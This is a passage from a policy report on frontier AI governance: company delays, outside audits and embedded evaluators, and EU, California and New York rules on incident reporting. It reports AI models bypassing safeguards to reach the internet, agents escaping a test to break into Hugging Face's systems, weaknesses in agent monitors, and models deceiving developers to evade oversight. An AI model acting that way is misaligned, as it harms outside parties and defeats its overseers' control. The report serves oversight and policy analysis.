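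Delays are potentially much more expensive, and two companies have recently accepted them. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on safety and security. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its filters against misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei calling such delays "costly".

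Safety and security work also takes up staff who would otherwise help the company compete. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work in recent months, and is now moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

Investors did not seem to mind the announcement, as Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market next opened. This is weak evidence that caution benefits a company financially, because share prices move for many reasons, and rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. But it counts against the idea that investors will always punish a company for slowing down.

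The delay may also have reduced Anthropic's lead very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. He expects a larger effect from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build better ones. He estimates that if Anthropic continued this practice as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

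Lifland wants a much longer pause, so he considers these steps helpful but far too small. His measure is right for people who want to give society more time. It is less suitable for judging whether Anthropic can protect its next model better, because six weeks of work by the security team can still help with that.

These decisions show that companies will sometimes take a precaution alone, at least when it is short and they can end it when they like. They are little guide to whether a company would accept a year's delay, which could make it fall behind the frontier. Penalties are also hard to set, because companies know far more than any government about what they gain by skipping a precaution, whereas in the example everyone knows the gain is 2. California can fine a company at most $1 million for one violation of a safety framework, which is unlikely to deter a company that would save even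 a few weeks by skipping a precaution.

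## Can outsiders check that a measure was carried out?

Penalties and conditional promises both depend on someone finding out whether a company took the precaution. Verification means establishing this from evidence rather than taking the company's word for it. The usual method is an audit, in which an outside party checks a company's safety claims and practices against stated criteria.

### What an auditor needs

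The rewritten promise on model weights gives an auditor criteria to check against, because the company fails if anyone who isn't on its list can open the weights. The auditor also needs access to the company's records, enough skill to notice that a backup server is missing from them, enough independence to report bad news, and the right to publish it. An audit that lacks any of these can mislead people even if everyone involved is honest.

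The first obstacle is often a lack of criteria. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There is also no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature before such claims and methods exist.

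An outsider without agreed criteria can still judge whether a company's argument holds up. METR (2026) did this with Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It judged the report's own evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. An inspector who checked only whether Anthropic had published a risk report would have passed the company despite this weak evidence.

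Another problem is that, until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research's business is testing models, and it has been preparing to work inside AI companies, so it benefits if people accept this argument. The argument is still a good one, because a test of the finished product can't reveal what a model did inside the company months before.

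Outsiders with more access can also compare what a company publishes with what it believes. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 but called a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, which a reader of the public report would have had little reason to suspect.

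Access is of little use to an inspector who lacks the skill to find flaws. METR's *Updates* describe how one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with someone from Redwood Research, also found vulnerabilities. A less skilled inspector might have confirmed only that the monitors were switched on. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

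Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. An auditor who does may soften a finding unintentionally. The right to publish matters because regulators can't use a secret audit to decide whether to impose a fine, and rivals can't use one to decide whether to match a precaution, though it can still help the company fix its problems.

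### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can both end in a pass but deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can conclude | Recommendation in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information that the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | A starting point for all frontier AI |
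| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements | Risks across the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | More than at AAL-2, but serious deception remains possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a company that is trying to deceive them | The company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

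No one in the industry had gone beyond AAL-1. For the higher levels, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to inspect the inner workings of models, the training processes, records of computing use, and minutes of the company's decisions. They also want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

Audit findings also become less reliable over time, because a company may change its model or the software around it the day after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, so they want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. Occasional deep reviews are enough for governance, which changes slowly. A new release or a serious incident should prompt another review, and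 software should continuously monitor the parts that change fastest.

The highest level is so hard to reach because it requires proving that something does not exist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 10,000 servers and has hidden a copy of its model on one of them. Auditors who inspect 100 servers at random have a 1 percent chance of finding it. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to inspect 9,500. No team could do that by hand, so someone would have to invent automated checks that cover nearly every machine and that the company can't tamper with. The checks would also have to avoid exposing the company's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest, for example, that an AI system could analyse material too sensitive for the auditors to read, then give them only a summary. The auditors would then need a reason to trust that system. The paper recommends funding this research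 and testing early versions at the leading companies.

Several contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess AI companies and would have more work if the industry adopted the paper's proposals. This is a reason to scrutinize the claim that everyone needs audits, but it hardly undermines the admission that half of the levels are out of reach.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

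In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same, but the arrangements that followed were quite different.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving such access to six people from METR. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, quotes the main terms. The six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

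In November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject and limits. Some of the terms in the table come from the assessors' announcements, and others from statements by OpenAI and Apollo Research quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Models, safety practices, incidents and risk management | Its own assessments, after redactions in preset categories |
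| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards, including failures that its monitors missed | Its own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
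| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | A report on released models only, after OpenAI has requested redactions |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks for its own pilot, starting in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and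 what OpenAI refused. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Critics made the same complaint about the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz thinks people should be glad that OpenAI started the programme voluntarily, but says it clearly falls short of Altman's promise. His criticism seems fair, since Anthropic's arrangement looks like a step towards AAL-2, while most of OpenAI's pilots address narrower questions.

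The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most serious restriction in Transluce's terms. Companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell, and Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. If Transluce found that an unreleased model had learned to deceive its testers, it could tell OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation board committee that receives the full report, but it could not publish the finding.

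Generous terms don't guarantee that much evidence gets published either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the categories in its October announcement. METR could freely give its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that, according to METR, had several plausible interpretations. Redactions mattered far less to the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

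Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This could be a good reason, since a report about the danger of racing shouldn't help competitors move faster. METR could at least tell readers how much was missing, which is much better than letting them think a shortened report is complete.

### Can employees speak freely?

Documents don't record everything, and Von Arx told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can talk freely only with staff the company has approved in advance, though OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can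 say so.

These rules took effect soon after a dispute over what staff may tell evaluators. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

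Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages, but the dispute could affect evaluators either way. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow may decide it is safest to tell an evaluator nothing, and the evaluator won't know what it missed. To avoid this, a company could publish what its staff may tell evaluators and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

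### Who counts as an auditor?

The White House Accord requires its signatories to use an outside auditor, but very different people could fill that role. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article in Fortune, objects that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope for the audit and announce a favourable result, which customers might take as an endorsement of the whole system.

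Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems, as the article discloses. Strict rules on qualifications would probably suit an accredited firm and keep out some of its competitors. But people with other interests largely agree with Desai. OpenAI, which has to hire the auditors, told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Brundage and colleagues, many but not all of whom also have a stake in auditing, made similar recommendations eight months before the Accord. These included accreditation for auditors and a supervisory body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

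Cotra's argument suggests that accreditation would solve only part of the problem. It can show that an assessor is competent and has no hidden ties to the company, but researchers have no reliable test for whether a model would resist human control. I think routine checks and scientific judgments should have different names. A firm with ordinary security skills can audit whether a company keeps an access list or isolates its test machines. METR's judgment of how close AI is to automating research is science done under uncertainty, and calling it an audit would make it sound more settled than it is.

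Some rules for assessors already exist. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, bases its own rules on the same standard. Companies have also begun to write rules for assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for assessors in September. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it should have a fixed limit. Otherwise, the company could hold back an embarrassing report by fixing the problem slowly.

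### Too few auditors, paid by the audited

METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it has also assessed Google and Meta. It raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but people are harder to find than money. The best training for this work is a job at a frontier AI company, but sensible rules on independence would make former employees wait before auditing their old employer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that smaller organisations combine their specialists in consortia. Large consultancies could add staff much faster, and Anthropic has hired Accenture, but they may not have many people who know how a training run can go wrong.

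Because the field is small, evaluators may also have social ties to the companies they check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too closely tied to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's record partly answers this criticism, since it publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and Anthropic gave it more access in October. This doesn't prove that METR would be as blunt about a finding that could stop a release.

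Payment creates a similar pressure. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it but says pooled or government funding would be better. If every company paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the auditors, no company could choose a lenient one. Until such a system exists, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work on standard terms.

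Refusing a company's money removes only some of the pressure on an outside assessor. Transluce accepts only computing, equipment and a place to work from OpenAI. But OpenAI has to approve the staff Transluce sends, and the two plan a larger assessment in early 2027, after the pilot. An assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. Goodfire's independence is even less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work than outside assessment, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

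Companies reasonably object that giving outsiders access creates more opportunities for theft. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models, and in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near misses. A company can reduce the risk by having assessors work on its own premises and devices, as OpenAI is doing with Transluce. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under similar controls.

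Those precautions protect the evidence during the assessment, but the company still has to decide who can read the results. A public report on weight security can give the number of agreed checks the company passed, while the full version goes to someone who can act on it. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, the full version goes to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it stays within the organisation under review. Brundage and colleagues would in some cases also send it to a regulator, which could judge whether the redactions were reasonable and, if the law allowed it, order the company to fix the problems the auditors found.

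## What do laws and technical standards now require?

An audit report is most useful to someone who can order a company to act on it. In the European Union, the European Commission has that power, and its AI Office oversees general-purpose models. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. California's SB 53 relies more on requiring companies to publish their safety plans and penalising those that break them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but adds an office that can write further rules.

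### Three laws compared

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. A provider must evaluate its model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail. The ten commitments in its Safety and Security chapter cover, among other things, a safety framework, a report on each model, and the handling of incidents. A provider that doesn't sign the Code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other means. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

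The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds are far lower than the million deaths or $100 billion in the Delphi study.

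New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. She signed the final version in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), most of the changes brought the act into line with California's SB 53, which had taken effect that January.

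| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Frontier developers; the main duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| What they must publish | A summary of training data; Code signatories also publish summaries of safety documents where this helps to reduce risk | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework and other risk documents |
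| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Outside assessment | Code signatories use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Not required; the framework must describe the company's approach to it | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
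| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General |

The penalties differ more than anything else in the table. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a penalty of 3 percent of revenue would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

Coverage is also less clear than the table suggests, because companies rarely publish how much computation they used. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies may well have been covered without outsiders knowing. SB 53 makes some provision for this problem. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, and must consider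 whether outsiders could verify which companies they cover.

### Could Washington override the states?

In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies need a court to agree with them or Congress to pass a federal law.

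Members of Congress have drafted several federal frameworks for AI, and at least two would override state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a proposal that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a text that would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

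The two drafts would protect the public quite differently. The House draft, as reported, would replace the state laws with similar disclosure requirements. The Senate draft would add a power that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains, so someone who wants strong regulation might accept losing the state laws in exchange.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California can accept federal incident reporting rules in place of its own if they are about as strict or stricter.

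### One duty, from recommendation to form

Incident reporting was among the measures that experts rated highest in the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues. In June 2025, an expert group convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It recommended "adverse event reporting", according to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*. A month later, the state senator behind SB 53 announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he had expanded the bill using the group's advice.

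Experts could support the recommendation without settling what an incident was. The legislature had to decide, and it chose four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, causes actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
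- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Three of the four clauses apply only if someone is hurt or enormous damage occurs. Under these clauses, a developer would not have to tell California that the weights of the most capable model in the world had been stolen unless harm followed. That is a strange result for a law meant to give early warning, since a warning would be most useful at the time of the theft.

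This weakness showed within months, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic's Mythos 5 incident, in which fifteen outside systems installed a malicious package, would probably have fallen short for the same reason: nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion.

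The EU's definition is broader. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds cybersecurity breaches and sets a reporting deadline for each kind of incident.

| What the model was involved in | First report due under the Code |
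|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed to the AI Office, was reportable under the EU's rules, but they warn that future incidents may not be. One reason is that the Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so a serious incident with a model used only internally might not be covered. SB 53 is better on this point because its reporting duty applies to any frontier model, released or not.

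The deadlines also depend on when the company has to start counting. Under the Code, it counts from when it becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the critical safety incident. Suppose a company learns on 1 March that someone has stolen its weights, and on 1 June that the thief used them to injure someone. In California, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only because of the injury, so the natural reading is that the report is due on 16 June. Under the Code, the first report would have been due on 6 March.

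Both reporting deadlines favour a company that doesn't look for incidents. Anthropic found its first three by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. If it had not searched, it might have had nothing to report, and its silence would not have broken either rule. A duty to report therefore works much better alongside a duty to monitor. Signatories to the Code are asked to track incidents, while SB 53 leaves each company to describe in its framework how it will identify them.

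California's short form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Reports under the Code cover much more, including the chain of events, who suffered harm, what the company has done in response and, later, the root cause. Signatories update an unresolved report at least every four weeks and file a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

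In California, the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must instead alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, so if an AI model attacks a company's systems, that company can report it without waiting for the model's developer to do so. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

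After that, SB 53 requires very little. The office can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, but the law gives it no power to order the company to fix the problem. The reports are exempt from public records requests, which protects sensitive details but also prevents other developers from learning from them. Several experts compared incident reporting to the system in aviation, where much of the benefit comes from that kind of learning.

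The number of reports is not yet public. The office has to produce its first anonymised summary from January 2027, but the summary may contain few useful lessons. So few companies are covered that a summary with enough detail to be useful could easily reveal which company it was about.

The law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that New York's 72-hour deadline is an improvement on 15 days. But a shorter deadline doesn't help with an incident that falls outside the definition. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself has asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards".

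### What the laws leave to the company

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a company's framework must cover, including capability thresholds, protections for unreleased model weights and risks from internal use. The company must describe how it approaches each one, but the law does not set a threshold, a standard of protection or a risk tolerance. A company that accepts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and one that accepts a 0.001 percent chance can both comply, and neither has to publish its figure.

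The law does make a company's own promises binding. This improves on the voluntary commitments, but it also rewards vagueness. Suppose one company writes that it will withdraw any model whose filters block less than 99 percent of dangerous requests in an outside test, while another writes that it "may consider" further precautions "as appropriate". If both companies' filters block 95 percent and neither withdraws its model, only the first has clearly broken the law. Its lawyers will probably advise it to make the next version vaguer.

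Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. They think current frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for letting outsiders hold it to account. To win a case over a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards", the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that no reasonable reading of the phrase fitted what the company did. Experts themselves disagree about what is appropriate.

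A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Had this rule applied when xAI dropped its commitment to outside testing, people would at least have had a stated reason to examine. But a company can still comply with the rule if its justification is poor.

Even a precise promise is hard to enforce without evidence of whether it is being kept. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the Attorney General must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its description matches the law's text. According to a California Assembly analysis, a July 2025 version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does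 not. New York's legislators also dropped an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Whistleblowers may be the best remaining source of evidence. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. If such an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. The law therefore does little to settle the uncertainty that followed the dismissals at OpenAI.

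The law bars a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its catastrophic risks or about whether it follows its framework, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. This ban may be easier to enforce than the frameworks, because a claim that outsiders tested a model is true or false however much the framework leaves open. The law also requires a company to describe and justify its redactions in published documents and to keep the full text for five years, so investigators could later find out what it removed.

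The EU also gives companies considerable discretion. Under the Code, each signatory sets its own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, but it must justify them to the AI Office, which receives its framework and model reports and can object. *From Principles to Rules* recommended a similar approach, in which a regulator watches how companies apply a broad principle. Success will depend on whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff to challenge a frontier developer's claims about its own model.

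Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's lighter approach as a first step. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law trusts them to design their safety practices and makes them disclose evidence that officials can use to check their claims and write better rules. The approach has spread to Illinois as well as New York. They accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller reports of serious incidents, and they list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices that the state still has to make. (Since finishing their work on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services and others have joined Anthropic and OpenAI.)

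New York can fill in the details more easily because its Department of Financial Services can adopt regulations and consider additional reporting requirements. The companies pay for the office that does this work. In California, Newsom has signed two further laws, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November he released recommendations for mandatory outside testing, state-set minimum standards and a power to order emergency shutdowns, described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies do not have to follow these recommendations yet.

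### How a standard gives a duty its detail

The AI Act requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for a model with systemic risk. A company and a regulator could disagree about what counts as adequate unless a technical standard specifies what to check.

Under EU law, a standard becomes a "harmonised standard" if the Commission requests it from the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, accepts the result and publishes a reference to it. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to have met the legal duties it covers. This gives the company certainty, and the regulator no longer has to rest its case on a single adjective in the law. Companies may comply in another way, but they must then show that it is good enough.

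No such standard yet does this for frontier models. The Commission's first request for AI standards, in 2023, concerned high-risk systems such as software for screening job applicants. That year, international bodies also published ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risks. Ziosi and colleagues judge that such standards mainly address narrow AI, which does one kind of task. An organisation could follow them and still have no agreed test for whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

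Faster drafting alone would not solve this. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus that a standard could record, and some new safety practices conflict with established risk management. A harmonised standard written now could therefore give legal protection to outdated methods. The exceptions are subjects that older security engineering already covers, such as access to model weights.

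Meanwhile, the Code serves some of the purposes of a standard. Under its security provisions, signatories state which attackers their protections are meant to stop, including insiders and outside criminals, and the Code then lists measures to take. This approach resembles the security levels that RAND proposed. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply, but it doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

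California has no equivalent. Its law requires a company's framework to describe how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Few such standards exist for frontier AI, and the best practices are largely what the industry already does, so for now a company can satisfy this clause without committing to much.

### Enforcement so far

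The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Each was titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer, thinks that title understates how serious the requests are (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A request is an early step, well short of a penalty, but a company can be fined just for giving incorrect or misleading answers.

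In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified the summer's break-ins as the first real test of the new powers. They are an awkward first case because OpenAI reported its own incident. A heavy fine might discourage other companies from reporting theirs, while no response would suggest that a company can let its models attack outsiders as long as it reports the attacks. The Commission could avoid both problems by counting the report in OpenAI's favour and focusing on whether the company had taken adequate precautions beforehand.

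In its most visible decision under SB 53, California decided that the law did not apply to the Hugging Face incident. Nine days after Pho's article appeared, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the law's definitions are due by 1 January 2027. They concern which models and developers the law covers, and SB 53 does not require the department to reconsider what counts as an incident.

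## Will voters and governments accept the measure?

California's legislature passed an AI safety bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a weaker one. Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they want strict rules for AI, so popularity alone evidently doesn't get a measure through. Its chances also depend on how hard organised opponents fight it, who bears the cost, and whether the government has people able to carry it out.

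### What Americans tell pollsters

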